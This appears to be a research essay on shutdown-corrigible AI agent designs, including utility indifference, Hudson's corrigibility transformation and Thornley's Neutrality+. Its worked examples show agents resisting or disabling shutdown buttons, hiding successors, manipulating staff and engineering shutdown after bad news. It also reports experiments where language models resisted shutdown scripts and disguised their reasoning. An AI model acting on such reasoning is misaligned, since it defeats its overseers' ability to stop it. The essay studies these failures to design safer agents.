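If the right offset depends on the situation, the agent could recompute it as the situation changes. The correcting term in *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) does this. Armstrong imagines an AI with explosives wired to it and a person holding the detonator. An ordinary AI that planned to defect would first take control of the detonator. An AI that didn't care whether the explosives went off would probably skip this step, since a simpler plan is more likely to work.

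To produce this indifference, Armstrong changes the AI's utility only in worlds where a chosen event happens:

new utility = old utility − U(event) + U(no event)

U(event) is the average utility the AI expects if the event happens, given everything that has happened so far, and U(no event) is the average if it doesn't. Subtracting U(event) removes the utility the AI expects from the event, and adding U(no event) replaces it with what the AI would have expected otherwise. Armstrong proves that an agent maximizing the new utility is indifferent to how likely the event is. Much of the method's appeal is that designers can use it without understanding the AI's goals.

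For a shutdown button, Soares and colleagues add a top-up to the utility of shutting down, and recompute it for each first action the agent could take:

top-up = (expected ordinary utility if there is no press) − (expected shutdown utility if there is a press)

In the paperclip example, we can count shutdown after one timestep as a press. If the second timestep yields 2 paperclips, the agent needs a top-up of 2 when somebody presses the button, and if it yields 20, a top-up of 20. These top-ups have the same effect as offsets of −2 and −20 on the long lives, and each offset is within the safe range for its case. After the top-up, Allow is worth 3 in the first case and the other two options are worth 2. In the second case, Allow is worth 21 and the others are worth 20. The agent leaves the button alone in both cases, and would do so however little it had to give up to interfere.

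Without a correction of this kind, Holtman's factory agent lobbied whenever it had any power to do so. The correction stopped the lobbying entirely, even when one round could have moved the button press by five timesteps.

An agent like this doesn't have one fixed ranking of trajectories, so, as Thornley notes, it violates Option Set Independence. Suppose the most it can do in the second timestep is make two paperclips. The top-up makes it indifferent between ⟨1, shutdown⟩ and ⟨1, 2, shutdown⟩. If it then gets a machine that could make 20 in that timestep, the top-up rises to 20, ⟨1, shutdown⟩ is worth 21, and the agent prefers it to ⟨1, 2, shutdown⟩, although neither trajectory has changed. Thorstad mentions that some philosophers don't think rationality requires this condition, so violating it isn't a fault in itself, and the faults of utility indifference lie in what the agent neglects.

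### No reason to keep the button working

The most serious fault is that the agent won't accept any inconvenience to keep shutdown working in the machines it builds. In an example from Soares and colleagues, the agent writes software for heavy machinery on a building site and can save a little effort by leaving out the code that stops the machines safely.

Suppose the careful software gives the agent an ordinary utility of 10 and the careless software gives 10.01. If somebody presses the button, the careful version leads to a shutdown worth 0, and the careless version leads to one worth −1,000 because the machines keep going. The top-up is 10 for the careful version and 1,010.01 for the careless one, so after a press the agent ends up with 10 or 10.01, exactly as it would without a press. The agent therefore writes the careless version, because it yields 0.01 more whether or not anybody presses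 the button.

Soares and colleagues prove that this happens however small the saving and however bad the resulting shutdown. The same goes for an agent that rewrites its own code. The cause is the minus sign in the top-up, which fully compensates the agent for any damage it does to the shutdown outcome. The LessWrong wiki's entry on *utility indifference* gives a general rule based on such cases, that one should never put a negative sign in front of a utility function. Soares and colleagues add that a later version by Armstrong avoids this failure, but that its agents still act as if they had false beliefs and so take bad gambles.

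The agent may also damage the button for unrelated reasons. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017), which concerns agents that try to learn and serve a person's preferences, gives the example of an AI that finds a better use for the button's hardware. In Holtman's factory, the corrected agent left the button alone if pressing or disabling it reduced car production by 1% for one timestep, but pressed or disabled it if doing so raised production by 1%. Holtman proposes building the button so that tampering always uses substantial resources. That seems feasible for a physical switch, but it is harder to guarantee for every way of influencing the people who use it.

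Holtman disputes part of the objection about successors. Soares and colleagues model an agent that has no reason to protect its utility function, because the function is outside the world and nothing can alter it. Holtman places the reward function inside the simulated world and finds that the corrected agent avoids replacing itself with a successor that would act on different goals, since that successor would do worse by the agent's present standards. He finds that the agent also preserves its goals for after the shutdown button is pressed, as long as there is some chance of a press.

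However, the agent will give up this protection for enough reward. Holtman offered it free petrol cars if it deleted its correction. It refused four cars but accepted six, fewer than it could build in one timestep, and then went back to lobbying. Adding a 10,000-point penalty for changing its reward function raised the required offer to about 5,000 cars. Holtman warns that too large a penalty would make the agent devote many resources to guarding against remote dangers such as meteorites, and make it easy to blackmail.

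Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, acknowledge a similar weakness in their version. Their agent pursues one reward function and then switches to another, and a correction at the switch compensates it for whatever it loses. The agent would neither gain nor lose expected reward by deleting the correction, so it has no incentive to keep it. They suggest subtracting slightly less than the full value of the new reward, which would give the agent a small incentive to keep the correction.

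### Planning as if shutdown will never come

Because both branches have the same expected value, the agent can choose its first action by considering only the branch where nobody presses the button. Suppose it can make five paperclips now or prepare to make six in the next timestep, and there is a 90% chance that somebody will shut it down before then. If nobody presses the button, preparing yields six paperclips rather than five, so the agent prepares. On average it produces 0.6 paperclips instead of five.

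Armstrong and O'Rourke prove that if an agent can't affect whether an event happens, giving it a fixed reward whenever the event happens makes it act as if the event were impossible. They call this "effective disbelief" and treat it as something designers may want. A shutdown button is different because the agent usually can affect whether people press it. Soares and colleagues found that this gives the agent a perverse incentive to arrange a press after bad news.

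*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) keeps the idea of computing rewards as if shutdown won't happen, but changes how the agent can avoid shutdown. In Hudson's example, an agent on a small grid heads for a target and passes a tile that may trigger a shutdown request. A button elsewhere on the grid disables these requests. If the designers penalize refusing a request, the agent detours to press the button. If they reward accepting one, the agent loops back over the tile to trigger more requests.

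Hudson's solution lets the agent refuse any request without penalty, and rewards it as though it had refused. For each action, the agent's reward is the value it predicts for taking that action while refusing requests, plus a small bonus if it chooses to accept them. The agent receives this reward when it chooses the action, before the outcome, and cares only about the reward for its current choice.

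Suppose that if the agent refuses requests, going straight to the target is worth 10 and taking the detour is worth 9, and that accepting a request adds a bonus of 0.1. Going straight and accepting is then worth 10.1, going straight and refusing is worth 10, and taking the detour and accepting is worth 9.1. So the agent goes straight to the target and accepts any request on the way. If reaching the target were worth 100 times as much, the same bonus would still be enough, because accepting no longer requires the agent to give anything up. Hudson found that the method worked in gridworlds, and that describing it in a prompt sharply reduced how often language models disguised their reasoning to avoid being caught and shut down.

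The agent still plans as if it will keep running, because each payment is calculated as if it will refuse every request. Extending the method to machines the agent builds requires a further modification, and Hudson's definitions assume that we already know which actions would create a machine that resists correction. The agent also faces no penalty for blocking requests if doing so uses no resources, so Hudson advises designers to make sure that disrupting the shutdown channel always leaves the agent at least slightly worse off.

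## Ranking lotteries while ignoring how likely shutdown is

An agent with one utility scale interferes with shutdown because it multiplies the value of each possible trajectory by its probability, so it can gain by changing the probabilities. Utility indifference cancels that gain by adding compensating utility, but the agent then neglects the shutdown button. Thornley's agent instead compares how well two options turn out at each possible trajectory-length, and ignores how likely either option makes each length.

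### From trajectories to lotteries

POST is a condition on preferences between trajectories, but an agent in the wider world chooses between lotteries, so it needs a matching condition, Preferences Only Between Same-Length Lotteries (POSL). An agent that satisfies POSL has no preference between two lotteries unless both give positive probability to exactly the same trajectory lengths. Thornley derives POSL from POST and three conditions that competent agents should meet anyway.

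Some pairs of lotteries have no trajectory lengths in common. To these, Thornley applies a condition called Negative Dominance, under which an agent that prefers one lottery to another must prefer some possible trajectory of the first to some possible trajectory of the second. A POST-satisfying agent has no preferences between trajectories of different lengths, so it has no preference between these lotteries.

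Lotteries that share only some of their lengths are harder to rank. Suppose an agent prefers more money in its user's bank account when two lives are equally long, but has no preference between lives of different lengths. Lottery A always gives a short life that earns $3. Lottery B gives a short life that earns $2 with probability 2/3, and a long life that earns $5 with probability 1/3. The agent prefers A's outcome to B's short life and has no preference between A's outcome and B's long life, so it seems natural for the agent to prefer A.

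Thornley argues that preferences like this would commit the agent to circular preferences. The argument uses Acyclicity, which rules these out, and a condition called Non-Arbitrariness. Non-Arbitrariness applies if the agent has any preference between lotteries that share only some lengths. It then requires the agent to prefer one option to another whenever the first is likely enough to turn out better and certain not to turn out worse. Suppose a 2/3 chance of turning out better is enough. The table shows what each of six options yields in three equally likely states of the world.

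| Option | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $3, short | $3, short | $3, short |
| B | $2, short | $2, short | $5, long |
| C | $1, short | $4, long | $4, long |
| D | $3, long | $3, long | $3, long |
| E | $5, short | $2, long | $2, long |
| F | $4, short | $4, short | $1, long |

A beats B in states 1 and 2, and the agent has no preference in state 3 because the lengths differ. B beats C in states 1 and 3, C beats D in states 2 and 3, and so on down the table. F beats A in states 1 and 2, which completes the circle. To avoid the circle, the agent must have no preferences between lotteries that share only some lengths. If the agent requires a probability higher than 2/3, a longer circle with more states gives the same result.

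Two of the six preferences, B over C and E over F, are harmless because both options allow short and long trajectories and the preferred one is better at each length. The problem comes from the other four, each of which compares an option that allows both lengths with an option that allows only one.

Non-Arbitrariness is the most debatable of the three conditions. An agent could prefer D to E but never prefer anything like C to D, perhaps because it favours options that rule out early shutdown. Its preferences would be lopsided but not circular. Designers want to avoid exactly this kind of agent, so it would be unwise to rely on competence alone to exclude it. Thornley says designers can also train for POSL directly, with the same method as for POST.

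### Why the agent won't pay to change the odds

POSL alone doesn't guarantee that the agent won't change the odds of shutdown, because an agent that lacks a preference might choose at random whether to change them. Thornley adds a condition called If Lack of Preference, Against Costly Shifts (ILPACS). Roughly, if an agent lacks a preference between some lotteries, it prefers not to give anything up to shift probability between them.

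Thornley gives the example of a free ice cream whose flavour depends on the spin of a wheel. The flavours are vanilla, chocolate, strawberry, mint and pistachio, and you have no preference between any two of them. For a dollar, the seller will bias the wheel towards a flavour of your choice, though no flavour can be ruled out. You would refuse. You would also refuse if you had to pay only when one particular flavour came up, or if, instead of paying, you would get a blander version of one flavour. This holds whether your lack of preference is indifference or a preference gap.

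In the exact version, lottery X consists of parts X₁, X₂ and so on, each with a positive probability, and the agent has no preference between any two of these parts. Lottery Y consists of matching parts Y₁, Y₂ and so on, also with positive probabilities, which may differ from those in X. If the agent weakly prefers every part of X to the matching part of Y, and strictly prefers at least one, it prefers X to Y.

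Thornley gives two further reasons to expect this of a competent agent. Suppose that on Mondays you can pick a flavour or spin the wheel, and on Tuesdays you have to spin but can bribe the seller. It would be odd to be happy to spin on Monday but pay a bribe on Tuesday, because if you like some flavours more than others, you should have picked one on Monday, and if you don't, you have nothing to gain from the bribe.

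The other reason is that training tends to discourage costly shifts. Suppose an agent fetches coffee and chooses at random between two identical cups. If it bribed the barista to hand over the right-hand cup, it would waste its user's money on something the user doesn't care about, so training would discourage the bribe.

Transitivity supports part of ILPACS too. Suppose bribing could give an agent some result Y₂ that it prefers to X₁, one of the results it might get without bribing. X₂ is at least as good as Y₂, so the agent would also prefer X₂ to X₁, but we assumed that it has no preference between those. So the agent doesn't prefer any result of bribing to any result of not bribing. This gives it no reason to prefer bribing, but doesn't show that it prefers not to bribe. ILPACS adds that preference, which is necessary for safety because an agent with no preference either way would sometimes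 pay the bribe.

To apply ILPACS to shutdown, we can divide any lottery into one part for each possible length of life. By POSL, the agent has no preference between these parts because their lengths differ, so by ILPACS it won't give anything up to shift probability between them. This condition is called Neutrality. Formally, for two same-length lotteries X and Y, if the agent prefers X to Y given one of the possible lengths, and weakly prefers X given each of the others, then it always chooses X.

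### Allow and Resist under Neutrality

The paperclip agent's choice between allowing and resisting shutdown is now different. The table's middle columns give total paperclips at each trajectory length, and the last column gives the average of the two totals.

| Option | If shutdown comes after one timestep | If shutdown comes after two timesteps | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 | 3 | 1.2 |
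| Resist | 0 | 2 | 1.8 |

Resist has the higher expected total because it makes the long life much more likely. But Allow gives one more paperclip at each trajectory length, so a neutral agent always chooses Allow. A neutral agent gives up no paperclips for this change in the odds, while an agent that maximized the expected total would give up as many as 1.6.

The offset that caused trouble on a single utility scale has no effect here. If we add 100 to the value of every long life, Allow and Resist both gain 100 in the same column, and Allow is still ahead by one. If the second timestep yields 20 paperclips instead of 2, Allow gives 1 and 21 and Resist gives 0 and 20. The agent also rejects Cause, which gives up a paperclip to make early shutdown almost certain, because Cause gives 0 and 2. It rejects Cause whether early shutdown was likely or unlikely to begin with, so designers don't have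 to find a payoff that is safe in both cases.

Neutrality rules out resistance only if, for every way of resisting, the agent has some way of allowing shutdown that keeps the same trajectory lengths possible, is better at one of them and is at least as good at all the others. Thornley expects this condition to hold almost always, because resisting uses resources that the agent could have spent on its goals. There are exceptions in which resistance uses no such resources or is indirect.

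When there are more than two options, Thornley also relies on Maximality, which rules out any option if the agent prefers another available one. Suppose the paperclip agent has a third option and no preference between that option and Resist. It still won't resist, because Allow is available and it prefers Allow to Resist. By the same reasoning, it never seeks shutdown when doing so uses up resources.

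The agent doesn't need good goals for this to hold. It can care only about paperclips, or about almost anything else, as long as it doesn't value resisting shutdown for its own sake. If it did, there might be no trajectory length at which resisting leaves it worse off.

Thorstad compares this kind of reasoning to a bad argument for not paying taxes. Either you will go to jail for non-payment or you won't, and in both cases you would be better off having kept the money, so you shouldn't pay. The argument leaves out that paying makes jail less likely. Similarly, an agent that does its best at each length ignores that it could live longer and achieve more. Thorstad calls the lost performance a "safety tax", and doubts that it is justified unless we have better evidence that agents would otherwise resist shutdown.

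Thornley discusses a similar case from the philosopher James Joyce, in which a shady character asks for $10 to protect your parked car. Whether or not someone smashes the windshield, you would rather not have paid. But you should pay, because you would rather have an intact windshield and be $10 poorer than have a smashed one and keep the $10, and paying makes the intact windshield much more likely. The neutral agent has no corresponding preference for ⟨0, 2, shutdown⟩ over ⟨1, shutdown⟩, so by its own standards it isn't missing out on anything.

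This answers the objection that the agent reasons badly, but not the objection about its performance, since the agent's user may well prefer the longer trajectory.

### Trading one length off against another

Neutrality often doesn't determine which option an agent will choose. Thornley describes an agent that can either add $1 to its user's account now (Exploit) or add nothing now and $3 at the next timestep (Invest). There is a 1% chance that shutdown comes before the next timestep. Exploit is better if the agent's life is short ($1 versus nothing), and Invest is better if it is long ($3 versus $1). Since neither option is at least as good as the other at both lengths, Neutrality doesn't determine the choice here.

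To settle such cases, we need to compare a gain at one length with a loss at another. Thornley assumes that, for each length, the agent's preferences over lotteries of that length meet the standard axioms of expected utility theory. Each length then has its own utility function, but we don't yet have a way to weigh a dollar in a short life against a dollar in a long one.

Thornley fixes this with a method inspired by the philosopher Frank Ramsey. Consider two gambles, each with an even chance of a short or a long life:

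- Early: ⟨1, shutdown⟩ or ⟨0, 0, shutdown⟩
- Late: ⟨0, shutdown⟩ or ⟨0, 1, shutdown⟩

The gamble Early puts the dollar in the short life, and Late puts it in the long one. If the agent is indifferent between them, the dollar counts equally in both lives. This method, the Ramsey Yardstick, doesn't require the agent to compare a short life with a long one, because both gambles allow the same lengths with the same probabilities. Designers can set the exchange rate between two lengths by training the agent to be indifferent between a suitable pair of gambles. The agent must learn both to choose at random between the two and to pick whichever one the designers improve, since random choice alone could also reflect a preference gap. Thornley proves that one such pair fixes that rate for every other pair of gambles.

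The proof requires Transitivity and a restricted form of the condition on indifference-shifted lotteries. This says that if two lotteries have the same probabilities for each length and the agent is indifferent between them, it remains indifferent when each is mixed in the same proportion with a third lottery. Together with Neutrality and the yardstick, these conditions also settle the choice between Exploit and Invest. If a dollar counts equally at both lengths, we can write Invest as (0, 3) and Exploit as (1, 1), with the short life first:

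1. Take a gamble with an even chance of each length and values (0, 2.5). By Neutrality, the agent prefers Invest to this gamble, because Invest is as good in the short life and better in the long one.
2. Move 1.25 from the long life to the short one, giving (1.25, 1.25). By the Ramsey Yardstick, the agent is indifferent to this move.
3. By Neutrality, the agent prefers (1.25, 1.25) to Exploit, because it is better at both lengths.
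4. By Transitivity, the agent prefers Invest to Exploit.

More generally, the agent adds up each option's expected utility at each possible length, without multiplying by the probability of that length, and picks the option with the highest total. Thornley calls this rule Neutrality+. In the example, Invest scores 3 and Exploit scores 2, so the agent picks Invest.

An agent that satisfies Neutrality+ acts like an expected utility maximizer that is certain it can't affect when shutdown comes. The agent doesn't need to believe this, and can have accurate beliefs about how to prevent shutdown. Thornley considers this an advantage over giving an agent a false belief, which it might later discover is false. The agent will still make long-term investments, just as a person who was sure that nothing could change their chance of dying at any moment would still save for retirement.

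The exchange rates weight the outcomes at each length, as probabilities do for an ordinary agent. If a dollar in the long life is worth 40 cents in the short one, Exploit scores 1.4 and Invest 1.2, so the agent takes the dollar now. Designers can therefore set the rates so that the agent plans as if early shutdown were likely or unlikely. Thornley points out that Armstrong's and Holtman's agents lack this flexibility, since they always plan as if shutdown will never come.

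However, the exchange rates don't change when the actual odds do. Suppose a dollar counts equally at both lengths and the agent learns that early shutdown is 99% likely. On average, Exploit then earns $1 and Invest earns 3 cents, but the agent still chooses Invest. It could correct for this by giving the long life less weight whenever its own actions made early shutdown more likely, but then it would no longer be ignoring the odds.

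If there is no limit on how long the agent might run, some exchange rates can make the sum of utilities over all lengths infinite. Thornley avoids this by choosing exchange rates that keep the total finite. For instance, the total is finite if the agent earns a dollar per timestep and the weight of a dollar halves with each extra timestep of life.

### Complete preferences in deployment

Under Neutrality+, the agent can compare any two same-length lotteries. Thornley argues that a competent agent in deployment only ever faces choices between such lotteries. If so, the agent's preferences are complete in deployment.

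Suppose an agent believes that a certain action makes shutdown after exactly ten timesteps impossible, so it gives that trajectory-length a probability of zero when it takes the action. If it updates its beliefs in the standard way, by conditioning on its evidence, the probability will stay at zero whatever it observes. In Thornley's example, even God's voice announcing the time of shutdown would not change the agent's mind. The agent might also accept a bet in which it loses everything if shutdown comes at that time and wins nothing if it doesn't. A competent agent wouldn't behave this way, so it will give a nonzero probability to every length that its other options leave open.

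The gaps still affect the agent's behavior in deployment, but indirectly. In training, the agent faces choices between trajectories of different lengths and learns to have no preference between them. It no longer faces such choices in deployment, but because of the gaps, it ignores how likely each length is when it compares same-length lotteries. Someone who watched the agent only in deployment might find no preference gaps, because if one of two tied options were improved, the agent would always choose it.

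Having complete preferences over these lotteries doesn't make the agent an expected utility maximizer. Thornley shows that it breaks Independence, the axiom that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery should not reverse the agent's preference. Take these three:

- X: ⟨1, shutdown⟩ with probability 0.8, ⟨1, 5, shutdown⟩ with probability 0.2
- Y: ⟨1, shutdown⟩ with probability 0.2, ⟨0, 5, shutdown⟩ with probability 0.8
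- Z: ⟨1, 0, shutdown⟩ for certain

The agent prefers X to Y, because both give 1 in the short life and X gives 6 rather than 5 in the long one. This preference reverses if a coin toss gives the agent Z on heads and X or Y on tails. Given a long life, the mixture with X is worth about 1.8 on average and the mixture with Y about 2.8, because Y is much more likely than X to give a good long life. The agent therefore prefers the mixture with Y. It ignores how likely a long life is, but it still takes into account how likely each kind of long life is, given that the life is long.

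### Why the theorems don't predict tampering

In the setting of Thornley's First Theorem, the pressed and unpressed outcomes have no length in common, so by POSL the agent lacks the preference that would lead it to tamper. Preventing a press, causing one and leaving the button alone differ only in how likely shutdown is, so all three have the same Neutrality+ score. If tampering uses up even a hundredth of a paperclip at one length, the agent leaves the button alone.

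The Second and Third Theorems don't apply either, because they assume Completeness over all lotteries. If we apply the Second Theorem to same-length lotteries alone, its conclusion is true but harmless. For example, Resist and Cause both score 2, and a slight improvement to Resist would make the agent prefer it to Cause, but not to Allow, which scores 4.

### Filling the remaining gap

So far, the agent's safety seems to depend on its having no preference between short and long lives. But we can fill that gap as well without giving the agent a reason to change the odds:

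1. Put lotteries in the same group if they give positive probability to exactly the same lengths. With two possible lengths there are three groups: short only, long only, and both.
2. Rank the groups in any fixed order.
3. Within each group, rank lotteries by their Neutrality+ score, and treat equal scores as ties.

A neutral agent's preferences are all within groups, so this ranking keeps every one of them and is a genuine completion. It is complete, because any two lotteries are either in different groups or have scores that we can compare. It is transitive, because it works like alphabetical order, with the group as the first letter and the score as the second. If the order of the groups is long only, then both, then short only, six of the paperclip agent's possible lotteries rank as follows:

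| Lottery | Possible lengths | Score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| ⟨0, 2, shutdown⟩ for certain | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| ⟨0, 0, shutdown⟩ for certain | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Allow | 1 and 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Resist | 1 and 2 | 2 | 4 (tied) |
| Cause | 1 and 2 | 2 | 4 (tied) |
| ⟨1000, shutdown⟩ for certain | 1 | 1,000 | 6 |

This agent prefers every long life to every short one, even a long life with no paperclips to a short life with a thousand. It would have a preference in all 36 pairs of short and long lives in the fact-finding example. The Third Theorem applies in full, since the agent would make a large sacrifice to exchange a guaranteed short life for a guaranteed long one. It still chooses Allow over Resist, because both are in the same group and Allow has the higher score. More generally, it never makes a sacrifice to shift probability between lengths as long as all of them remain possible.

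This ranking violates Better Chances. The agent prefers a long life to a short one, but if resisting shutdown used no resources, it wouldn't care whether its chance of the long life was 10% or 90%. It still satisfies the condition when all the lives being compared have the same length. Neutrality+ can already conflict with Better Chances when two lotteries mix short and long lives in different proportions. The new ranking extends the conflict to the simplest case, where the only possible outcomes are one short life and one long one.

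Thornley's reply about the windshield also no longer applies to the completed agent, because it relied on the agent having no preference between ⟨0, 2, shutdown⟩ and ⟨1, shutdown⟩. The completed agent prefers the first and could make it much more likely by giving up one paperclip, but doesn't. By its own standards, it is like someone who wants an intact windshield but won't pay $10 to protect it. Philosophers may call this unwillingness irrational, but it also keeps the agent from resisting shutdown.

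### What the agent would pay for certainty

This ranking's weak point is the boundary between groups. Suppose the agent believes it can destroy the shutdown button and make early shutdown impossible, but only by making no paperclips. This option leads to ⟨0, 0, shutdown⟩ for certain, and it ranks above Allow in the table. It would still rank above Allow if allowing shutdown yielded a million paperclips at each length, because the score matters only within a group. So the agent would give up any number of paperclips to make early shutdown impossible, but none to reduce its probability to 0.0001%.

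Changing the order of the groups changes what the agent will make sacrifices for. If the short-only group is at the top, the agent will accept any loss to make early shutdown certain. If the group with both lengths is at the top, it will accept any loss to keep both possible. This second ordering violates Negative Dominance, although it sounds safer. For example, if the long-only group comes second, the agent prefers a gamble between ⟨0, shutdown⟩ and ⟨0, 0, shutdown⟩ to a certain ⟨0, 5, shutdown⟩, even though it ranks both possible results of the gamble below the certain one.

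An agent that kept its preference gap would not be entirely safe here either. Allow leaves both trajectory lengths possible and destroying the button leaves only one, so by POSL the agent has no preference between them. With only these two options, it would choose at random, so it would sometimes destroy the button no matter what it had to give up. The completed agent destroys the button every time if it ranks the long-only group highest.

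The argument that a competent agent never gives a possible length zero probability therefore protects both agents. An agent's behavior depends on whether it thinks shutdown is impossible, not on whether it really is. The argument shows that such certainty would be a mistake, but a generally capable agent could still make it. An agent that saved computing time by rounding very small probabilities down to zero would make it routinely. A neural network that had learned in training to give up a lot for certainty might also give up nearly as much for something very close to it.

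## Where an agent that ignores the odds of shutdown may still resist

An agent that follows Neutrality+ won't give up a paperclip just to run for longer. But it will resist shutdown if resisting improves its results enough at some trajectory length, and it may block shutdown by accident while doing something else. Thornley argues that such cases are rare and that people can deal with them. Some of the supporting arguments follow from Neutrality+, while others depend on guesses about what resources resistance would use up.

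### Accidental resistance

Suppose an agent that cares only about paperclips builds its factory in the most convenient place, which happens to be on top of the only button that shuts it down. Nobody can reach the button any more, but the agent gave up nothing by blocking it, since all its resources went into making paperclips. Neutrality only rules out resistance that requires a sacrifice, so it doesn't rule out building the factory there.

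Thornley replies that if the button had been somewhere else, the agent would have left it alone. People can therefore set up several ways of shutting the agent down, so that it is very unlikely to block them all by chance. This works well if the obstructions are independent. If each of four switches had a 1% chance of ending up under a factory, the chance of losing all four would be one in a hundred million.

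Extra switches also help when an agent ignores a shutdown request and keeps working, because a switch that cuts the power doesn't need the agent's cooperation. Neutrality doesn't discourage the agent from continuing, since continuing takes nothing away from the task. Biyani and colleagues analysed the reasons agents gave for not complying with shutdown requests, and task prioritisation was among them.

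However, the switches aren't independent if they all rely on the same people. Critics on AI safety forums point out that a paperclip agent could have reasons to manipulate people unrelated to shutdown, such as getting their help to make paperclips. Staff who trust the agent completely won't use any of the switches. Thornley expects that when neutral agents resist on purpose, they will do so openly and without sacrificing much, because they won't give anything up to hide it from people who might shut them down. That follows from Neutrality if avoiding shutdown is the only benefit of hiding, but subtle manipulation may also work better than open manipulation. Someone trying to take over a company would probably be patient and discreet even if they had no fear of being killed.

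The agent might also build other agents to help it, and those might resist shutdown. Thornley answers that the easiest way for the agent to get a capable helper is to copy itself, and a perfect copy of a neutral agent is also neutral. To make an equally capable helper that isn't neutral, the agent would probably have to retrain it, and would then face the problem of getting the helper to do what it wants. People could also watch for this more easily than for every possible form of resistance. In a forum comment, Thornley concedes that POST by itself doesn't guarantee that the agent will not create new agents, because it would do so if that looked good enough at every trajectory length.

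The answer therefore depends on which helper is easiest to obtain. One critic imagines that a neutral agent takes 99,000 keystrokes to create and an ordinary paperclip maximizer only 55,000. Those numbers are invented, but an agent won't always find it easiest to copy itself. If its parameters are on its developer's servers, it may be unable to copy them and might download some other model instead.

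### Surviving as evidence of power

An agent can also learn from the fact that it is still running. Suppose the paperclip agent can allow shutdown as before, or choose an option Thornley calls Resist*. If it chooses Resist* and is still running at the second timestep, it will conclude that it is more powerful than it thought, and so expect to make ten paperclips in that timestep rather than two. In this table, a paperclip adds the same amount to the score at both trajectory lengths.

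| Option | Paperclips if shutdown comes after one timestep | Paperclips if shutdown comes after two | Chance of the longer life | Neutrality+ score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 | 3 | 0.1 | 4 |
| Resist*, many resources | 0 | 10 | 0.9 | 10 |
| Resist*, few resources | 0 | 11 | 0.1001 | 11 |

Allow is better in the short life and Resist* is better in the long one, so Neutrality doesn't settle the choice. Neutrality+ does, and it favours Resist*. The agent chooses Resist* because, given a long life, things go better if it resisted, not because it is trying to live longer.

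Thornley's most interesting reply is that an attempt requiring less effort would be better still. If the agent barely tries to resist and survives anyway, it must be very powerful, so it expects eleven paperclips. Neutrality then rules out the high-effort attempt, because the low-effort one is as good in the short life and better in the long one. The low-effort attempt raises the agent's chance of survival only from 0.1 to 0.1001, so people can almost certainly still shut it down.

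I doubt this holds in general. Of every 1,001 agents that survive after such a feeble attempt, about 1,000 would have survived without it, so survival is mostly a sign that people weren't going to press the button.

For example, suppose there is a 10% chance that the agent is strong and would make 20 paperclips in the second timestep, and a 90% chance that it is weak and would make two. If it allows shutdown, its chance of survival is 10% either way. Resisting raises this chance only if the agent is strong. A token effort then raises it to 10.1%, and a determined effort, which forgoes the one paperclip the agent would have made in the first timestep, raises it to 90%.

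The agent learns almost nothing from surviving a token effort, so it still expects about 3.8 paperclips in the second timestep. If it survives a determined effort, there is a 50% chance that it is strong, so it expects 11. Allow scores 5.8 and the determined effort scores 11. A token effort would score barely more than Allow even if it used up nothing. The agent therefore makes the determined effort, and if it is strong, it will probably succeed.

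Thornley also replies that this kind of evidence matters less as agents learn how powerful they are. In the same example, an agent that knew it was strong would allow shutdown, because that scores 22 and making the determined effort scores 20. An agent that knew it was weak would also allow shutdown, because the scores would be 4 and 2. This reply follows from the rule, but it gives the least protection when an agent is new or has just become much more capable.

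Thornley also points out that surviving after allowing shutdown is a different kind of good news, because it suggests that people will let the agent pursue its goals. Thornley expects this news to matter more because agents will be less sure about people than about their own power. In the original case, it would have to raise Allow's total in the long life from 3 paperclips to more than 9, and we can only guess whether it would.

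Finally, people can make resistance less attractive by making it use more resources, training the agent to dislike it, or pledging not to trade with agents that resist. Thornley says that even a weak and patchy aversion would help, and it would settle cases that are nearly tied. But to prevent Resist* in the table, the aversion would have to outweigh more than three paperclips at each length, or more than 3.5 to prevent the version that uses fewer resources. A pledge would have to deter an agent that has just beaten the people who made the pledge.

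An experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, described by Thorstad, gives some evidence about how dependable an aversion would be. They gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. The three most capable models resisted between 88% and 95% of the time. Telling the models to comply cut this to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. An instruction isn't a trained aversion, but the results suggest that a method that works on one model may be too weak for another.

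### Hiding a successor

Forum critics have given a related example, in which a paperclip agent is about to build a successor that will make paperclips whatever happens to the original. If people find out, they will shut the agent down and fight the successor. The agent ignores the effect on its own shutdown but still cares about the threat to the successor, so it acts in secret.

Suppose that building the successor openly yields 2 paperclips in a short life and 6 in a long one, while building it secretly yields 1 and 10. Secrecy uses up one paperclip, but in the long life it keeps people from fighting the successor. The totals are 8 for building openly and 11 for building secretly, so the agent builds secretly. Secrecy also makes an early shutdown less likely, although the agent gives no weight to that.

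Thornley's point about good news also applies here. If the agent builds the successor openly and people leave the agent running, they are probably willing to cooperate, so they may not fight the successor either. It would also be odd for people to fight the successor but leave the agent that built it switched on.

The agent gives the long life the same weight however unlikely it is. Whether secrecy helps the agent therefore depends on the most probable reason for its survival, given that it did survive. If people approved of the successor or never noticed it, the agent had nothing to gain from secrecy. If they tried to shut the agent down and failed, they would fight the successor, and secrecy would have helped. Developers will rarely if ever see such situations in training, so they can't easily check what the agent expects to happen in them. I think this problem is more serious than the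 factory, because adding more switches doesn't reduce it.

### Managing the news

The utility-indifference agent had a reason to build an arm that presses its shutdown button after an unlucky coin toss. Soares and colleagues call this kind of behaviour "managing the news", and an agent that follows Neutrality+ will do it too.

Suppose an agent earns $1 for its user in each of its first two timesteps, and a coin toss determines what happens next. If the toss is unlucky, the agent will run for a third timestep but earn nothing in it. If it is lucky, the agent could earn $3 in the third timestep, but there is an 80% chance that people will shut it down first. Before the toss, the agent can build a robot that will resist shutdown on its behalf if the toss is lucky, which cuts that chance to 20%.

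| Trajectory | Total earned | Probability without the robot | Probability with the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| ⟨1, 1, shutdown⟩ | $2 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| ⟨1, 1, 0, shutdown⟩ | $2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| ⟨1, 1, 3, shutdown⟩ | $5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

If the agent runs for two timesteps, it earns $2 with or without the robot. If it runs for three, it earns $2.50 on average without the robot and about $3.33 with it. The robot raises the average because four in nine of the three-timestep runs now follow a lucky toss, rather than one in six. If the robot is free, Neutrality itself requires the agent to build it.

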